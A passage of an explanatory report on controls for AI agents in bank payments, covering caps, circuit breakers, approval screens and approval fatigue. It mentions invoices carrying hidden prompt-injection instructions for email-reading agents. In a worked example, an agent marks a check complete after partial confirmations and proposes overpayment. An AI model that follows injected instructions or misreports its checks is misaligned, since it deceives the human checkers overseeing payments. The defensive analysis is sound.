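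Ordinary permission checks do not stop a fraudster from changing bank details through an AI agent, because the agent itself has permission to update them. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a vendor's article, compares such an agent to a "confused deputy", a trusted system that an attacker with less access manipulates into acting for them. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for about $88,000, seen on October 22, that also carried hidden instructions for AI agents that read email. The invoices are evidence that criminals are trying this method, but not of how often it works.

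The company can also lose an unwritten control. EPC Group, a consultancy, gives the example of a clerk who pauses to wonder whether the company has already paid a supplier. If the supplier appears in the records under two spellings, an agent may resolve the discrepancy by paying both.

Companies can use such agents without building them. Agents in Microsoft's Business Central accounting software can handle accounts payable from start to finish, according to Braintree's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026). Braintree, a Microsoft partner, leaves finance leaders to decide where people stay involved.

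The usual advice is to separate the powers again. KPMG recommends treating each agent as a real identity and naming one executive who is accountable, and lists credentials whose permissions have grown as a warning sign. PYMNTS's *CFOs Turn to AI Harnesses as Agentic Capabilities Scale* suggests that finance chiefs think of an agent's harness, the software that limits what it can do, as an extension of their financial controls. For supplier records, the division could look like this:

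| Party | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Read the supplier's request and propose a change | Edit the record or prepare payments |
| Records checker (a person) | Call the supplier and approve the change | Approve the first payment to the new account |
| Payment agent | Read the approved record and prepare payments | Propose or make changes to records |
| Payment checker (a person) | Approve the payment | Approve changes to that supplier's record |

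A payment agent that finds a mismatch between an invoice and the record should refer it to a person rather than ask the intake agent to fix it. It should also take the account number from the approved record, never from the intake agent's message.

### Six payments to a changed account

On March 2, an email that appears to come from the cash-machine firm gives the bank a new account number. The bank pays the firm $48,000 in the middle of each month. The fraudster controls the firm's mailbox, so they can send invoices with the false number and intercept emails about missing payments. If the fraud lasts until late August, the bank sends six payments and loses $288,000.

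Six fraudulent payments is a bad case, since UK businesses made an average of 1.7 per invoice or mandate scam in 2025, and a firm that is owed $96,000 after two months will probably phone. But the table still shows how much the timing of a control matters.

| Control | What happens | Loss if no other control works |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each payment | The payment, invoice and record match, so the checker approves | $288,000 |
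| Second person approves the change | The checker sees that the account has moved abroad and rejects the change | $0 |
| Callback | The firm says its account has not changed | $0 |
| Cooling-off period | The firm receives a letter and objects before the March payment | $0 |
| Different approver for the first payment | The approver sees that the account number is two weeks old and calls the firm | $0 |
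| Daily report of payments to changed accounts | An employee calls the firm the day after the March payment | $48,000 |
| Supplier statement, requested by phone in late April | Two invoices are unpaid | $96,000 |

The last two losses assume that the bank recovers nothing.

None of these controls works every time. Suppose the person who approves the change catches half the false changes, the callback catches 90 percent, and the approver of the first payment catches 30 percent. If their failures are independent, all three miss the fraud 3.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7), and the expected loss falls from $288,000 to about $10,000.

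In practice, the employee who calls the supplier and the two approvers may not fail independently. If the employee skips the call but records that the supplier confirmed the change, the approvers will tend to trust the note. If this happens one time in five and they always trust it, the expected loss is at least $57,600. The bank should therefore attach the phone system's record of the call to the change, so that the approvers do not have to rely on the note.

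A 20-minute callback by an employee who costs $80 an hour costs about $27. If a fraudulent change would lose the bank $96,000, of which it would recover a fifth, and callbacks catch 90 percent of fraudulent changes, the callback pays for itself when more than about one change request in 2,600 is fraudulent. For a supplier that bills $200 a month, the threshold is about one in 11, so the bank could reasonably skip the call and rely on a name check and a cooling-off period.

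## Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers

At the error and recovery rates used earlier, reviewing a $1,000 wire costs more than it saves, so a bank could reasonably let an AI agent send one without human approval. But if a fault makes the agent send hundreds of them, a rule applied to each payment separately will let them all through.

Such a rule also misses a large payment split into small ones, and overspending by several agents that share a budget but have no data on each other's spending. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, warns that a series of valid payments can exceed an intended spending limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Human approval doesn't reliably prevent this, because the parts may go to different checkers on different days.

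### What a 15-minute delay costs

The amount that can leave before anyone reacts is the number of payments per minute, times their average value, times the minutes until someone stops the agent. If a faulty agent sends 40 payments a minute of $1,000 each and an employee notices after 15 minutes, the total is

40 × $1,000 × 15 = $600,000

A velocity cap limits the number or total value of actions in a period. With a cap of $20,000 an hour, the agent would reach the limit after 20 payments, or about 30 seconds. The approval gate would hold the rest, so $20,000 would leave instead of $600,000. How quickly someone noticed would also matter much less, since the total would be the same after five minutes or 50 minutes.

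However, the cap resets every hour. If the fault began at 10 p.m. and nobody looked until just before 8 a.m., the agent could send $20,000 in each of ten hours, or $200,000 in total. The bank therefore also needs a daily cap, or a rule that stops the agent when it hits the hourly cap.

This cap should cover only payments the agent can release without human approval. The $48,000 payment to the cash-machine firm would exceed it, but a person has to approve that payment anyway, so it can count toward a separate, larger limit.

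### How to count

The simplest accurate method is a rolling-window total:

1. When a payment is ready for release, the gate adds up everything the agent has sent in the past 60 minutes.
2. It adds the new payment.
3. If the sum is $20,000 or less, the gate releases the payment and records the amount and time.
4. Otherwise, it holds the payment and alerts a person.

A counter that resets on the hour is easier to build, but an agent could send $20,000 at 9:59 and another $20,000 at 10:00.

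A refilling allowance, which engineers call a token bucket, spreads payments out:

1. The agent starts with an allowance of $5,000, which is also the maximum.
2. The gate adds $250 a minute until the allowance is full again.
3. If the allowance covers a payment, the gate subtracts the amount and releases the payment.
4. Otherwise, the payment waits.

The faulty agent would send five payments within seconds and then one every four minutes, or $8,000 in 15 minutes. It could send at most $5,000 + 60 × $250, or $20,000, in any hour. A bank that set both the maximum and the hourly refill to $20,000 would allow almost $40,000 in an hour. The limit can also delay legitimate payments when they come in bursts. If ten $1,000 invoices arrived together, the last would wait 20 minutes, which few suppliers would notice.

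One limit is not enough, because each type of build-up needs a total over different payments. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Limit on payments without human approval | Amount | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Per invoice | The amount of the invoice | An agent that keeps paying the same bill |
| Per payee, over 30 days | $5,000 | A large payment split into small ones |
| Per agent, over an hour | $20,000 | One faulty agent |
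| All agents, over a day | $100,000 | The same fault in several agents |

A payment has to fit within all four limits. The gate should check all four before it adds the payment to any total. Otherwise, a payment that fails the last check will still count toward the other three limits.

The limit across all agents matters because agents that run on the same model may fail together. Ten agents, each capped at $20,000 an hour, could send a total of $200,000 in an hour.

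The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, already expects this kind of check on split orders. In February 2026 it told investment firms that they must limit the whole order as well as its individual parts, and check the running total of the parts, partly to catch software stuck in a loop. Firms must also prevent traders from getting around a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. For a bank's payments, the invoice is the equivalent of the whole order.

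A thief can still evade the payee limit by using several accounts in different names. A bank can make this harder by limiting its total payments to all accounts it first paid in the past 30 days.

### Stopping the agent altogether

A cap holds the payments that exceed it, but the agent keeps working. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when a measured quantity crosses a line:

1. Software outside the agent tracks warning signs, such as payments per minute, possible duplicates and payments that the gate has held.
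2. If any of them crosses its line, the software suspends the agent's login and alerts the people responsible.
3. The agent stays stopped until an authorized person restarts it.
4. After the restart, the agent works under a lower cap, say $2,000 an hour, for a trial period.
5. If the trial goes well, the bank restores the normal cap. If a warning sign returns, the breaker stops the agent again.

Trading firms use similar breakers. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the UK text of an EU rule, requires a trading system to shut off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. *AllPath* (2026) describes an AI trading agent that loses its autonomy if the account's value falls too far below its peak. A person then has to confirm the agent's changes until someone resets the breaker. The breaker never tripped, so the deployment doesn't show whether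 it would have worked.

A circuit breaker should not depend on the model to recognize that something is wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market with 400 agents that traded as three language models had in earlier tests. Without safeguards, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash. None of the seven published trading agents whose code Wang and Saxena examined enforced such a limit outside the model. These were academic designs, but banks may have similar gaps. The paper cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

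### Several agents on one limit

*Global Coherence* (2026) shows that agents cannot protect a shared budget by checking only their own spending. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10 and neither has spent anything. Each can spend 6 without exceeding the budget, but together they would spend 12. The paper recommends naming an owner for the limit and adds that showing the number to every agent is not enough.

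A limit in each agent's credentials is not enough to enforce a cumulative limit. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, the budget on a credential is a ceiling for that credential, not a running balance, so other software has to track the total.

The bank can instead give each agent a fixed share of the limit. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote its rules for brokers' access to markets, it gave the example of a broker that splits a $1 million credit limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges. The broker may not raise one exchange's share because another's is unused. Fixed shares require no communication between the exchanges, but they can block a legitimate $250,000 order at one exchange while $800,000 is unused at the other four.

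The alternative, called reservation, is one shared total that the gate checks and updates in a single step at release. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) tests this approach. In its baseline case, 20 units of a 100-unit cap are already used, and a new payment of 60 fits because it brings the total to 80.

If a second payment of 60 arrives and the bank checks each payment against the 20 units already used, each fits within the limit of 100, but releasing both brings the total to 140. With reservation, the gate raises the total to 80 as it releases the first payment. It then holds the second because 80 + 60 exceeds 100.

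Kurz and colleagues first built 144 histories of a single request by combining eight workflows with 18 changes. Across the histories, the bank withdrew the agent's authority, an approval went out of date, or the payment cap or the bank's ability to cover a loss changed. A separately written reference program allowed release in 21 histories and blocked it in 123. A version that reused the state from an earlier assessment wrongly allowed release in 23 of those 123. Two versions that rechecked the current state matched the reference program's decisions in all 144.

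A further test ran two 40-unit payments against a cap of either 70 or 100, in 624 orders of events. With the cap of 70, either payment fits alone but the two together do not. Both current-state versions again matched the reference every time. A version that reused only old figures for the cap and for loss coverage differed from the reference in 188 of the 624 orders.

All of these cases are constructed, so 23 in 123 is not an estimate of how often a real bank would release a payment wrongly. The programs also followed the same specification, so they would share any mistake in it. The results support repeating the checks at release, but they do not show how much the shared total would slow a busy payment system.

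In 56 of the 624 runs, the total ended above the cap even with current checks, because the bank lowered the cap after releasing a payment. Cutting an agent's limit during an incident stops new payments but does not recover money already sent.

### What happened at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders it had already filled, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

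Knight's order router once had a counter that stopped it from trading after it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting old code that had relied on it but was no longer in use. Seven years later, a technician updated seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. New orders activated the old code on that server, and without the counter, it kept trading after the orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

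Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The firm's monitoring screen did not display limits or generate alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

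The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5 against this kind of failure in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to set total credit or capital limits in advance and use software that rejects orders exceeding them. Brokers must count orders when they enter them, not when they trade, although they may discount orders that are unlikely to trade. The SEC calculated that a malfunctioning program could enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million during a two-minute delay in detection. The SEC's first penalty under the rule was $12 million, against Knight.

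The reasons for Rule 15c3-5 apply to a bank's payments, perhaps more strongly than to trading, although the rule itself does not cover them. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and its loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in positions it had built up. A bank that recovers 20 percent of the money in its misdirected wires loses the other 80 percent. Payments can also usually wait a few minutes for a person to review them, whereas a trading opportunity may not last that long.

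### Setting the line, and the cost of false stops

A limit that is too high offers little protection. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a firm whose orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. According to the SEC, the firm had set its controls "so high that it rendered them ineffective". To set a cap, a bank can start from the agent's busiest legitimate hour. If that was $17,000, a cap of $20,000 leaves some room for growth, while a cap of $1 million would have let the whole $600,000 through.

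A tight cap will sometimes stop legitimate payments. Suppose this happens twice a month and each case takes half an hour of staff time at $80 an hour, which costs $960 a year. In the example above, the cap kept $580,000 from leaving. If the bank would have recovered a fifth of that anyway, the cap saved $464,000. It is therefore worth its cost if such a fault happens more than once in about 480 years.

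If each stop also delayed payroll and cost $5,000 in penalties and overtime, the annual cost would rise to about $121,000, and the fault would have to happen at least about once every four years to justify the cap. The best response is to give payroll its own limit, because raising the general cap would weaken protection for every other payment.

An outsider could also deliberately trigger false stops, for example by flooding the invoice mailbox to halt the bank's payments. The bank can reduce the damage by scaling its response to the severity of the problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that range from slowing one unusually active agent to pausing all non-essential agents. An early warning at, say, $16,000 would give staff time to investigate before the cap stops any payments.

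The bank should record how often each limit triggers, as ESMA expects of investment firms. A cap that has never triggered may be set correctly, set too high or broken, so the bank should test it with simulated payments.

### Who may restart the agent

Anyone on duty should be able to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Restarting it is riskier and should require two people: one who can explain what went wrong and one from risk management who does not direct the agent. The agent's own login should not have permission to restart it.

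Trading rules make a similar division. ESMA does not allow traders to override a hard limit, alone or with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows a firm to send a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it.

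A restart should not reset the agent's running totals. If it did, an employee who restarted a faulty agent five times in an hour would let it send another $20,000 each time.

### Payments stranded by a halt

When a breaker trips, some payments will be partway through the process.

| Where the payment is | What staff should do | Does it count toward the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Recheck it against the original documents | No |
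| Approved but not released | Recheck it, and confirm that the approval has not expired | Not until release |
| Sent, with no reply | Find out what happened before sending it again | Yes, until the bank knows it failed |
| One of two linked payments completed | Complete the second or try to recover the first, with a new approval | The completed payment does |

Staff should not simply release the queue, even if a checker approved the payments before the halt. Whatever tripped the breaker may also have affected those payments, and the checker did not know about it.

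A payment that gets no reply can also cause agents to exceed the limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents with a budget of one payment each. The first agent sends its payment but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns that agent's share to the budget. The second agent, which has already made its own payment, spends that share too. The first payment then goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

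The gate should therefore keep counting an uncertain payment until the bank has proof that it failed, even after the 60 minutes of a rolling window have passed. Several payments with lost replies could then use up the whole cap and block legitimate payments, so someone has to investigate them promptly.

Kurz and colleagues recommend giving every held payment a responsible person, a substitute, and deadlines for reviewing it and updating the customer. If a deadline passes, the case should go to someone more senior, but the payment should stay on hold. For wages due on Friday, the deadline must leave the senior person enough time to send them by another route before the payment network's cutoff.

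## What the human checker sees

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It sent them about $902 million. The extra $894 million was the principal of Revlon's loan, which was not due for another three years, and it came from Citibank's own funds. Three people had reviewed the transaction, as the bank's rules required.

### How three people missed $894 million

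Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest owed so far. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), the easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The principal would go to an internal "wash account", and only the interest would leave the bank.

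By default, the software wired every payment out of the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL. The checker and a senior manager, who gave final approval, also believed this was enough. The manager wrote, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

The screen seemed to confirm that the principal would stay in the bank. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, notes that the user had clearly directed the principal to an internal account. Before releasing the payment, the software warned that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give an amount or distinguish principal from interest. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank and clicked "YES".

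The checker found the error the next morning while reconciling the previous day's payments. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment firms refused to return about $500 million. A district court let them keep it, but the Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the firms had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

A fourth approver with the same false belief about the software would not have helped, but a different screen probably would have. The existing screen displayed the settings the maker had chosen, and staff had to work out for themselves what those settings would do. If it had shown that $902 million was about to leave the bank when the interest due was $7.8 million, the checker would not have needed to know about the other two fields.

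Approval prompts for AI agents can leave out information that users need to make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the agent's proposed command but not what it would do to the files.

### What belongs on the screen

A checker who reviews an agent's action needs to see what the action will do, why the agent proposed it, and what the bank does not know. Most of this information should come from the bank's own systems.

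| What the screen should show | Where it should come from | What a checker could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payee, account, amount and date | The payment held at the approval gate | The agent's summary gives a different amount |
| The result, in a sentence or two | Software outside the agent | Principal will leave the bank along with the interest |
| The original instruction, word for word | The email or ticket from the person who asked | The agent dropped a condition |
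| What has changed | A comparison with earlier payments | The account number is three days old |
| The evidence | Original documents in the bank's records | The invoice is addressed to another company |
| Earlier steps that affect this one | The log of the agent's actions | The agent edited a record and then relied on it |
| What is unknown | Checks that failed or did not run | Nobody has confirmed the payee's name |
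| How to undo the action | The payment network's rules | The bank cannot recall the payment |

The exact details should come from the stored copy that the gate will later release, not from the agent's summary.

The original instruction matters because an agent can misunderstand a task and then carry out its own version without error. If a manager wrote "pay half now" and the agent's note reads "pay the invoice", the checker can catch the mistake only by reading the manager's words.

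The screen needs a separate line for each piece of missing information. If the name check did not run and the screen does not show this, the checker may assume that the payment passed. "Name check not completed" takes up little space and gives the checker a reason to wait.

The line on whether the action can be undone helps the checker decide how much doubt to accept. A checker who is 95 percent sure about a refund to the bank's own customer can reasonably approve it, but the same doubt about a $50,000 instant payment justifies a phone call.

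IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that make the risk plain, rather than long logs or raw data. The full supporting information could easily fill several pages, so a bank can put the result and the exact details at the top of the request and link each statement to the record behind it.

IMDA also suggests letting a person edit the agent's plan for a complex action before approving it. In a bank, this would weaken maker-checker, because a checker who changes the amount has prepared part of the payment. Somebody else should then approve it. It is simpler for the checker to reject the payment with a reason and for the agent to submit a new one. IMDA's suggestion of a written justification for high-risk decisions fits banking better. For a large wire, the checker could name the document that supports the amount.

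### A test of four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether screen design affects what people approve. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent builds a file from the full invoice rows, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know what the user asked for and what went into the file.

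The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The short prompt briefly described the action.
- The detailed prompt added its exact settings, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order.
- The consequence screen had the same facts as the full log but organized them differently. It quoted the instruction first, then combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do, with links to the records. It did not label the action as a violation.

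Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on harmful ones, for 960 in total. The tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
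| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means people found the task more demanding. Volunteers also answered questions about what the action would do, and got 57.1 percent right with the short prompt, 76.7 percent with the full log and 81.7 percent with the consequence screen.

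Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganizing it is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the consequence screen may be no better at preventing unsafe approvals. However, it was about five seconds faster to use and no more demanding.

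Volunteers also rejected more legitimate requests with the consequence screen, about one in seven compared with one in 12 with the short prompt. The consequence screen would still be worthwhile for large payments. If the study's rates applied to 1,000 wires of $50,000 each, with the same 0.5 percent error rate and 20 percent recovery as before, it would prevent about $62,000 more in expected losses than the short prompt. Checkers would also reject about 58 more correct wires, but even at $100 each in staff time and delay, these would cost only $5,800. The extra reading time would cost less than $400.

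A bank should not expect the same rates, because the volunteers were not bankers and half of the requests they saw were harmful. A checker who rarely sees a wrong payment may look less carefully. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and with only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful volunteers could have affected the results.

The consequence screen worked no better than the full log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each. A short statement may not adequately explain how money or data passed through several records. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compact diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

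The volunteers saw statements prepared for the study, but a bank's software would have to work out the consequences itself. The researchers tested a program that does this by tracking which files an agent used to make other files. It flagged 107 of 120 prohibited actions, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, and 51 when they were partial. A bank that does not log everything its agent reads and writes will therefore have gaps in its consequence statements. The study did not test whether people notice when such a statement is wrong.

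### Whether to show the agent's explanation

The agent can also justify the payment, which could help the checker spot a mistake in its reasoning. For example, if the justification shows that the agent used April's prices for work done in March, the checker knows what to correct.

Some evidence supports showing explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision after AI advice by about 16 percent, although the interval runs from no effect to a 33 percent increase. The share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Explanations did not measurably reduce people's tendency to overrule wrong advice.

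In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 70 percent of the answers were correct. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and another saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| What people could consult | Average time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
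|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones. That would be a poor trade for a bank, which can lose far more on one wrong payment than it spends on rechecking a correct one.

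The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. But a payment agent does something similar when it writes a note supporting its own proposal. People in the explanation group also could not open the article, whereas a checker can usually open the invoice.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences written by AI, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. When people saw only its search results and quotations from sources, without its argument, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without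 help, but this difference was not significant.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to about 85 percent when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Showing only its verdict and a confidence score also made them less accurate when it was wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about IMDA's suggestion that approval requests could include a confidence score.

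In a later round, when the reviewers had more experience, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. A bank should therefore test its screen on experienced checkers as well as new ones.

These results are easier to reconcile if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent.

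None of these experiments involved payments, but together they support showing the documents first and the agent's argument later, if at all. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recommend that trusted software write the approval text from the action itself and put the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The agent's note is most useful when it points to something the checker can open, such as a clause in a contract. The rest of the note deserves less weight because, as IMDA warns, a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

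### One supplier payment, before and after

Suppose the firm that services the bank's cash machines charges $1,200 per machine and sends an invoice for 40 machines, or $48,000. The head of branch operations tells the agent to pay only for machines that the branches have confirmed. Thirty-one branches, each with one machine, reply. The agent proposes to pay the full invoice, and the checker sees this:

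> Payment ready for approval: $48,000 for February cash-machine servicing. The invoice matches the contract, and branches have confirmed the work. All checks passed. Confidence: 97%.

The invoice matches the contract, and some branches have confirmed the work. A checker who opened the invoice would find the right supplier and amount and probably approve the payment.

After a redesign, the screen contains the following:

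| Part of the screen | What the checker reads |
|---|---|
| Result | Pays $48,000 for 40 machines. Branches have confirmed 31. |
| Payment | Wire to the servicing firm, account ending 4471, on March 16 |
| Instruction | "Pay the February invoice, but only for machines the branches have confirmed." |
| Changes | None. Same account and amount as last month. |
| Evidence | Invoice, contract and 31 branch confirmations |
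| Earlier steps | March 12: the agent wrote to 40 branches. March 13: it marked the check complete after 31 replies. |
| Unknown | Whether the firm serviced the other nine machines |
| Undoing it | Before release, reject the payment. Afterwards, ask the firm or its bank to return the money. |
| Agent's note | Closed until the checker opens it; marked "Written by the agent, not verified" |

The checker can see the problem from the result and the instruction alone. The checker rejects the payment, and the agent submits a new one for 31 machines, or $37,200. The other $10,800 can wait until the remaining branches reply. The redesigned screen has no confidence score, because a score of 97 percent would have encouraged the checker to trust a payment that broke the instruction.

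If the new screen takes two minutes longer to read, the extra time costs about $2.67 at $80 an hour. The firm wants to keep its contract, so the bank might recover 90 percent of a $10,800 overpayment and lose $1,080. In the volunteer study, the catch rate was 31 percentage points higher with the consequence screen than with the short prompt. If the redesign raised the catch rate by the same amount, it would be worth the extra time as long as at least one payment in about 125 had an error like this.

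The bank could also have software compare the number of machines on each invoice with the number of confirmations and hold any payment where they differ. A person would still have to find out whether the nine replies are missing because the firm did not do the work or because the branches have not answered their email.

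## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

A better screen helps only if the checker examines it carefully. In April 2024, a Citigroup employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and the second official assigned to check the entry missed the error. Gandel and Franklin (2025) made the error public in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*.

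The error began when a sanctions filter blocked four payments totaling $280. Citigroup cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. The bank processed the credit the next morning. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the account balances, and the bank reversed the entry after several hours. No money left the bank.

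*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that Citigroup told Fortune it could not have executed a payment of that size. Even so, two people had let through an amount about 540 times the bank's market value. Neither article explains why the checker missed it. A high volume of requests is an unlikely reason, since staff rarely used that screen. Software that rejected any credit above, say, $10 billion would have stopped the entry without relying on anyone's attention.

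Approving an action without really checking it is rubber-stamping. One common cause is approval fatigue, the decline in real scrutiny as requests accumulate.

### Thirty-three hours of checking a day

If a bank's agents propose 2,000 actions a day and each takes one minute to check, checking them all takes about 33 hours. The bank would need six people, each checking for six hours a day. Two people working the same hours would have about 22 seconds per proposal.

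If 0.2 percent of proposals are wrong, checkers see 499 sound proposals for each bad one. Someone who checks 360 a day would see fewer than four errors in a five-day week, on average. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time, so a bank that judged checkers by overall accuracy would not notice.

### Why scrutiny declines

A heavier workload reduces the catch rate even if the checker stays alert, because the checker has too little time to find some errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets worse with each one. With a capacity of 50 reviews and 125 difficult actions by a coding agent, 39 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 22 percent when the reviewer was sent 72 percent of them. Because this result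 follows from the assumed fatigue curve, it isn't evidence that a bank's checkers have such a limit, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

People may also respond to too many approval requests by turning them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Approval was automatic in 80 of these, and some of those users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and public reports rarely mention the errors that reviewers caught, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. A bank's checkers usually can't turn off the approval gate, but a button that approves a whole batch has much the same effect.

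Habituation means responding less strongly to a request because many similar ones have been harmless. It can happen even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well people spot dangerous commands from its coding agent. According to the website Hyrax, participants caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent). The share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A bank's checker who reviews one payment a minute would reach 50 prompts within the first hour.

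But even the fresh reviewers missed about 83 percent, so habituation explains only a small part of the failure. Hightower (2026) notes that the figures come from Anthropic's own study, and they support the company's decision to make automatic review the default in a product it sells.

A similar decline may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would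 justify more approvals and leave less to comment on.

When wrong proposals are rare, checkers expect to find few of them, even on their first day, and most of the proposals they reject turn out to be sound. Suppose four of 2,000 proposals are wrong, and checkers reject 70 percent of the wrong ones and 3 percent of the sound ones. They would reject about three wrong proposals and 60 sound ones, so about 95 percent of their rejections would be mistakes. Security teams face the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, explains that even very accurate detectors produce too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

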